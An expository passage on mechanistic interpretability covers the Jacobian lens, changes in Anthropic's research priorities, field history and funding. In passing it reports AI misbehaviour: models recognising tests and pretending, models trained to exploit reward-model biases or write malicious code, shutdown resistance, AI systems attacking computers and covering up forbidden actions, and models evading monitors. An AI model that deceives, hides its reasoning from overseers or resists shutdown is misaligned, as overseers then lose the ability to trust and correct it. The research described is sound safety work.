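Steering requires researchers to choose a concept in advance. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens, a way to read a model's internal representations without that step. It lists the words that an activation tends to make the model produce, either immediately or later in the text.

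The older logit lens assumes that a direction means the same thing at every layer. The Jacobian lens instead estimates how the remaining layers will transform the stream. A small change at token t and layer n affects the final stream at that token and every later token t′, and a matrix of gradients describes the effect. The lens averages these matrices over many positions in 1,000 ordinary texts:

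Jₙ = average of ∂(final stream at t′) / ∂(stream at t after layer n)

lens scores = W_U × norm(Jₙ × stream after layer n)

W_U is the model's final set of weights, as in the logit lens, and "norm" is the rescaling the model always applies before using them. Suppose a model's stream has only two numbers. The model represents "test" as (1, 0) at layer 20, and later layers swap the numbers to give (0, 1). The logit lens decodes (1, 0) directly, which gives an unrelated word. Jₙ includes the swap, so the Jacobian lens first converts (1, 0) to (0, 1), which decodes to "test".

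Averaging across texts separates what an activation generally means from what it does in one text. If a direction raises a word's score by 1 in one text out of 1,000 and doesn't change it in the others, its average effect on that word is 0.001. A word whose score it raises by 0.3 in every text has an average of 0.3 and ranks far higher.

When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. As it did, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". The words the lens showed were more worrying in alignment tests and in two models trained to misbehave.

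| Words in the lens | Where they appeared |
|---|---|
| leverage, manipulation | Alignment tests in which the model was considering its strategy |
| panic | Alignment tests that provoked an emotional reaction |
| fake, fictional | Tests that the model had recognised as tests |
| reward, bias | A model trained to exploit the biases of reward models |
| secretly, trick | A model trained to write malicious code |

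Removing the directions that represent "fake" and "fictional" sometimes revealed hidden harmful behaviour in the model. Researchers found these directions by a different method, so this supports the Sonnet 4.5 result, although removing them could also have side effects.

In a more general experiment, suppressing the representations that the lens reads left a model able to write fluently, but it struggled with complicated reasoning. If elaborate deception also needs these representations, a model should not be able to hide all of it from the lens. This extrapolates from other kinds of reasoning, however, and a simple dishonest habit might not need the representations at all.

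The lens also has technical limits. Unless extended, it can detect only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) found that some positions in the text contribute very noisy gradients, which make the average less accurate. Their "J++" version groups similar activations, computes a separate matrix for each group, and learns to exclude the groups that give poor readings. It more reliably found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

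Even a perfect reading would only list words, without showing how they relate. "Secretly" might describe the model's plan, the user's plan or a character in a story. Auditing the two models trained to misbehave was also easier than a real audit, because the researchers already knew what was wrong with them. Researchers still have to test a suspicious word by intervention, as they do with an SAE feature.

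The researchers also used the lens's main idea to train a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved when nobody interrupted it, and removing the new representations, such as "honest" and "integrity", largely undid the improvement. This resembles the feedback on a model's reasoning that Olah hoped for. The training may also make the lens less useful as a check, since developers who train a model to represent words about honesty should expect to find those words with the lens.

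### Anthropic changes its priorities

On 3 December 2026, almost exactly a year after DeepMind's announcement, Anthropic described a similar change. For years its team had mainly tried to decompose models fully into parts that people can interpret. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved over the past year towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise, some of it at a higher level than individual features.

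This is partly because written reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide to how models reach their answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The method that explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown may therefore fail on newer models, because more of their reasoning is visible only in their activations.

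Lindsey also describes a growing demand for investigations after something has gone wrong. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic wants to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what prompted the action, and to explain the causes to the public. The team also hopes to predict how a given kind of training will affect a model's behaviour, which would let developers prevent some incidents.

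This is a clear change of method. Amodei presented features and circuits as the way to build his MRI, while the tools his company has recently used in audits read a model's state without explaining how the model computed it. The change doesn't formally abandon his goal for 2027, because a tool could detect most problems without listing every part of a model.

### Do practical tasks crowd out understanding?

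The first comment on DeepMind's announcement objected to choosing projects by their foreseeable benefit. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that a researcher who considers only plans likely to show a benefit within ten years may never produce anything comparable. The commenter also suggested that people who constantly ask about their impact steer themselves away from deep science.

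DeepMind's researchers partly agree. They differ over how much undirected research the field needs, but recommend about two weeks of free exploration before looking for a task that can test the result. They argue that curiosity-driven research is already popular, so the next person to join the field will probably do more good by working on a practical problem.

Their best example, the work on Sonnet 4.5, gives the critics some support. It began when somebody wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey told DeepMind that he finds objective tasks helpful for checking a result at the end, but not very helpful during the research. Some steering directions stopped the model from mentioning tests but left its behaviour unchanged. A team that had aimed only to stop the mentions would have succeeded with those directions, and might have ended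 its research there.

The defence also depends on how many others are doing basic research. It was more persuasive in 2025, when Anthropic was still mainly pursuing full decomposition. Now that both companies have moved away from that goal, a new researcher may contribute more by working on the problems they left behind.

Another reply to Gao's essay gives a safety reason for some people to keep working on those problems. Developers who rely on a signal such as a probe have an incentive to train or select models that don't trigger it, so the signal gradually becomes less useful. In the worst case, a model would in effect encrypt its thoughts. The commenter expects a deeper understanding of the mechanism to be harder to evade and to show developers what to repair. Nobody has demonstrated this on a capable model, but the same problem threatens every tool that Anthropic and DeepMind now use.

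### What would change each side's mind

If the ambitious view is right, researchers should soon be able to routinely explain networks with a few hundred weights, and then networks with thousands. They should also be able to replace the real activations across a whole layer with descriptions and do little damage. Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible. If AI agents worked on AlgZoo's networks for years and still couldn't explain them, that would be a strong reason to give up on explaining language models, which are more than a million times larger.

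Pragmatists expect simple tools to keep finding real problems in each new model before its release. Google DeepMind says it would welcome a highly complex method, including one from ambitious research, if it verifiably did better on an important task. It would also count against the pragmatists' view if simple tools stopped working. For instance, suppressing a model's awareness of tests might no longer affect its behaviour, even though other evidence showed that it was still pretending.

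Hendrycks and Hiscott expect detailed explanations to keep failing on unusual inputs. They think the attention the field receives should depend on its track record, so a better record ought to persuade them that it deserves more. The most relevant success would be finding a mechanism that let researchers predict a dangerous failure in a leading model when neither behavioural tests nor representation engineering had revealed it.

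A harder version of the auditing game would test all three views. Some models would have a hidden goal and others none, no team would get the training data, and the teams would differ only in whether they could look inside the models. Counting both discoveries and false accusations would replace the 80% and 5% in the opening example with measured rates. Those rates would still come from models that people had deliberately corrupted, and a model that became deceptive on its own might hide its deception differently.

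## Who did the research, where it appeared and who paid

Until about 2023, two groups of researchers studied the inner workings of language models and knew little of each other's work. One published at academic conferences on language, and the other mostly on websites and forums. The second group had different funders and traced its methods to the online journal Distill.

### Distill, 2017 to 2021

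Shan Carter and Chris Olah, then at Google Brain, launched Distill on 20 March 2017 with support from OpenAI and DeepMind. Their announcement, *Distill* (Carter and Olah, 2017), described clear explanations, notation and diagrams as central to science. They hoped a proper journal would earn researchers credit for such work. Nielsen, a member of the steering committee, explained in a post with the same main title that Distill had joined the standard indexing systems for this reason.

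Articles were web pages with interactive diagrams. Distill (2018) reports that Gabriel Goh discovered gaps in his own understanding while building one for his article on momentum, a way of speeding up training. Other articles linked to notebooks where readers could rerun and change an experiment in the browser. More than 6,000 people, about 3% of those who viewed these articles, opened a notebook. Peer review took place on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where readers could follow the discussion and suggest corrections after publication.

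By August 2018, Distill had published only 12 papers but had reached more than a million readers. Its papers averaged 23 citations, which would have put it in the top 2% of journals, though the editors admitted that this is easier for a small journal. They were less successful with the Distill Prize, which offered $10,000 for outstanding explanations of machine learning. According to Distill, the prize's $125,000 in funding came from Olah, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jeff Dean of Google, DeepMind and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The editors received 59 submissions for 2018, some of them lecture series many hours long, and by August they still hadn't chosen a winner.

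Distill published *Feature Visualization* and then the Circuits thread, a series on InceptionV1 that began in March 2020 with *Zoom In* and ran until April 2021. Distill's format suited this work because readers could compare a neuron's visualization with the photographs that activated it. The format may also have favoured image networks over language models, whose neurons are much harder to illustrate.

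In July 2021, Distill's editors announced a one-year break that they said might become indefinite. Distill (2021) explains that they no longer believed in the journal's original purpose. They thought open-minded institutions took good interactive articles seriously wherever they appeared, while conservative ones ignored them even in a journal. They saw the main obstacle for authors as the effort required, along with the need for a rare combination of scientific and design skills.

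The editors, who were volunteers, were also exhausted. Helping an author improve an article could take 20 to 80 hours, and they then had to decide whether to accept it. Because so few people wrote in this style, many of the articles were by editors, which critics saw as a kind of corruption. The editors withheld several of their own articles to avoid that impression, even though they thought readers would have valued them.

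### From a journal to a company website

Distill's editors recommended that most authors self-publish. They thought authors often get faster and more useful advice from colleagues they consult than from journal reviewers. They also suspected that formal review would catch more errors if it concentrated on important or controversial papers.

Olah and other members of the circuits team, by then at Anthropic, largely followed the editors' recommendation. Their Transformer Circuits thread, hosted on the company's website, began in December 2021 with Elhage and colleagues' mathematical framework. Work on induction heads, toy models of superposition, sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs later appeared there too. Researchers could publish long papers with interactive diagrams as soon as the papers were ready, and add corrections later.

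Distill's editors had valued the way authors from different institutions could publish in the journal without any one of them seeming to own the result. The editors thought independent websites could do the same, but the new arrangement lost this advantage because Anthropic's thread belongs to the company that employs the researchers and sells the models they study.

Later events only partly support the editors' view of peer review. The most important checks on Anthropic's results, such as Yin and Steinhardt's study of induction heads and Heap and colleagues' test of sparse autoencoders on random networks, came from researchers who chose an influential claim and tested it. But Yin and Steinhardt's study appeared three years after Anthropic's paper on induction heads. A reviewer could have asked for such tests before publication, even if only Anthropic's researchers had the models to run them.

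### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Olah introduced the word "mechanistic" to set circuits apart from saliency maps. The word took on other meanings as more people joined the field. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings, which the table applies to four kinds of work.

| Meaning of "mechanistic" | Vig's patching study of gender bias | Clark's study of BERT's attention heads | A safety researcher's list of SAE features, with no intervention | SHAP scores for a loan |
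|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical: finds causal mechanisms inside the model | Yes | No | No | No |
| Broad technical: describes any of the model's internals | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Narrow cultural: comes from the mechanistic community | No | No | Yes | No |
| Broad cultural: belongs to AI interpretability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The shift from the narrow to the broad technical meaning was probably unavoidable, because nobody can reverse-engineer a network without first looking inside it. The cultural meanings are odder. Neel Nanda wrote in a popular 2022 guide that mechanistic work "feels distinct" because of its culture and research taste. He counted activation patching as mechanistic, but not ROME, a fact-editing method that relies on it. Jacob Andreas, who studies language models at MIT, remarked in 2024 that the distinction seemed to depend mainly on the authors' social network.

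Readers who search only for papers that use the word "mechanistic" will miss Vig's study, which fits the term's strictest technical meaning better than many of those papers.

### Complaints about rediscovery

Language researchers already had their own interpretability community before the circuits team arrived. Their BlackboxNLP workshop began in 2018 and quickly became one of the most popular at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In 2020, the ACL's main conference gave interpretability its own track. Other machine-learning researchers took little notice of this work. At ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, more than three times as many papers in 2020 cited work from the main computer-vision conference as cited work from any ACL conference.

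Olah's contrast with saliency maps made sense in image research, but researchers who studied language already routinely examined neurons and tested them by intervention. When the circuits team turned to language models in 2021, its goals and methods largely continued that work, though neither group seems to have noticed at first.

Many of the newcomers came from outside language research, or even from outside machine learning, and studied the same models because they feared that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival. Until mid-2023, they mostly shared results on the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups, and at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing because a better understanding of models might help companies build more dangerous ones. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that the newcomers may have mistaken the language researchers' absence from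 these forums for a lack of interest, when many of those researchers didn't know the forums existed.

Once mechanistic researchers began submitting to academic conferences, language researchers complained publicly. Andreas joked in 2023 that it was again the time of year "when we reinvent probing". Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP and co-author of the ROME paper, wrote that one new paper ignored about five years of relevant work, including better baselines. That paper, by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others, was about representation engineering, which Hendrycks now recommends as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability. Belinkov apparently found the difference between the two approaches less noticeable than their shared neglect of earlier work.

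Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) report in *Unboxing the Black Box* that mechanistic researchers replied that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave. Each side was right about some of the work. Earlier researchers had described individual attention heads, but the account of induction heads was new in explaining how two heads work together. Activation patching, however, was older than Nanda's guide suggested. Because earlier work was neglected, users of sparse autoencoders also had to relearn lessons that language researchers had already drawn from probes.

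### How the two communities came together

Belinkov invited mechanistic researchers to submit to the ACL's conferences and workshops. At a 2023 BlackboxNLP panel on the divide, Nanda acknowledged that his community had become more interested in academic conferences, but not in those run by language researchers. One deterrent was the ACL's restrictions on posting papers online before review, which it has since dropped.

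In 2024, the first mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML had organisers from both the mechanistic and language sides, including Nanda, Atticus Geiger and the language researcher Mor Geva. In 2025, BlackboxNLP, the oldest workshop on the language side, held a competition to find circuits and causal variables, tasks that had come largely from the mechanistic side.

Self-interest contributed to the merger. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that students wanted supervisors in mechanistic interpretability, funders wanted people to give grants to, and many language researchers adopted the label to join the discussion.

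The November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues is the clearest sign that the division has faded. Its 27 authors include Barez and Geva, who helped organise the ICML workshop, as well as Saphra and Yanai Elazar, who developed amnesic probing. The survey includes work from the 1980s and 1990s in the field's history, although that work predates the field's name. One figure uses colour to show which cited works were formally published, which is useful in a field that relies heavily on blog posts. According to the University of Oxford, the survey has already informed teaching at Edinburgh and will be the basis of an Oxford course in early 2027, so students on these courses will learn probing and circuits as parts of one subject. Oxford also announced that the survey will contribute to a handbook.

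### Training programmes and free tools

Academic databases show little of the growth of mechanistic interpretability. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science, a large index of scholarly publications, and found that works on "interpretable machine learning" rose from 4 in 2014 to 960 in 2024. A search for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning" returned only 23 works for 2024. The real number was certainly much higher, because the index doesn't cover blogs and forums and many relevant papers don't use the term.

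Much of the growth came through short training programmes. MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers, has been a main way into the field since 2021. In the winter of 2022–23, Redwood Research ran REMIX, a programme in which junior researchers looked for mechanisms in language models and tested their findings with causal scrubbing. ARENA, a course in London for people who want to work on AI safety, includes exercises on circuits.

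Free tools let people start doing research without joining a laboratory. Nanda's TransformerLens, a software library from 2022, lets users record and change a language model's activations with a few lines of code. That December, he began publishing a list of 200 open problems, many suitable for beginners. Neuronpedia later let people look up features and draw attribution graphs in a web browser.

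These tools also influenced what people studied. Small open models such as GPT-2 small were the easiest to work on, and beginners often chose projects from a list written by one person. Anthropic's publications had a similar influence. After its 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders, many groups quickly took up the method, although language researchers had been interested in sparse representations for years. When several groups work on the same method, they can compare results and find its faults sooner, but fewer people are left to try something else.

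### Who paid

DARPA was the main public funder of explainable AI, while most of the money for mechanistic interpretability came from philanthropists and AI companies. In October 2021, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for alignment research on deep learning systems. Interpretability was one of four topics, and applicants could ask for up to $1 million over two years. In February 2025, the foundation announced a second call, for about $40 million in grants across 21 areas of technical safety research, several of which involved looking inside models.

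The companies paid for work that needed their own models. Only Anthropic could train sparse autoencoders on Claude, and only OpenAI could train them on GPT-4, so these two companies largely decided how researchers would first apply the method to leading models. The teams were closely connected. Olah worked at Google and OpenAI before Anthropic, Cammarata left OpenAI and later joined Goodfire, and Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, had led a research team at Google DeepMind. A few dozen people moving between four companies can quickly spread both a method and its untested assumptions.

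The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, again led by DARPA, but didn't specify a budget.

### Goodfire's investors and OpenAI

Goodfire, founded in 2024, is mainly an interpretability company. In April 2025, it announced a $50 million funding round led by the venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures, with Anthropic among the other investors, in *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. It raised another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. The two rounds total more than twice DARPA's budget for its whole explainable AI programme, although investors' money also has to pay for building and selling products.

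Goodfire offers customers a platform for examining, changing and monitoring their models. In one project, it used interpretability during training to halve a language model's hallucinations. In another, it identified a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease by examining a model that the company Prima Mente had trained on epigenetic data, which concern how cells switch genes on and off. The second project is close to Olah's old idea of "microscope AI".

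OpenAI considered buying Goodfire in 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times that summer, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The price would have been at least four times Goodfire's February valuation. A separate newsletter from The Information reports that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

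On 16 November, as the report of these talks spread, OpenAI announced another arrangement with Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as the four outside organisations that will work on site to evaluate the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models. The protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Goodfire will need both because it has an obvious reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, which has considered buying it, and because one of OpenAI's main competitors is among its investors.

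### Did the field get too much?

Supporters argue that knowledge of how models work has to keep pace with what models can do. When Anthropic invested in Goodfire, Amodei called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable. His company stood to gain from the investment, but it had also been funding its own team since 2021, before there was much of a market for the results. Another argument for the field is that training a new researcher takes years, so developers have to start hiring before they urgently need answers. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI urgently needed to know why a model had attacked a computer system.

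Critics reply that the field became more popular than its results justified. In 2023, Segerie argued that too many safety researchers had chosen interpretability, which already had a large share of the newcomers but few practical successes. Saphra and Wiegreffe thought some of the funding might disappear if the safety community lost faith in the approach. Barez and colleagues, who support the field, warn that it could divert resources from other work.

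The criticism is strongest where the money or people would otherwise have gone to other safety research, as with philanthropic grants and places on training programmes. In 2023 and 2024, too many of these probably went to variations on sparse autoencoders, before anyone had properly compared the method with linear probes. The criticism applies much less to Goodfire's $200 million, since venture capitalists would probably not have funded a rival approach to AI safety instead.
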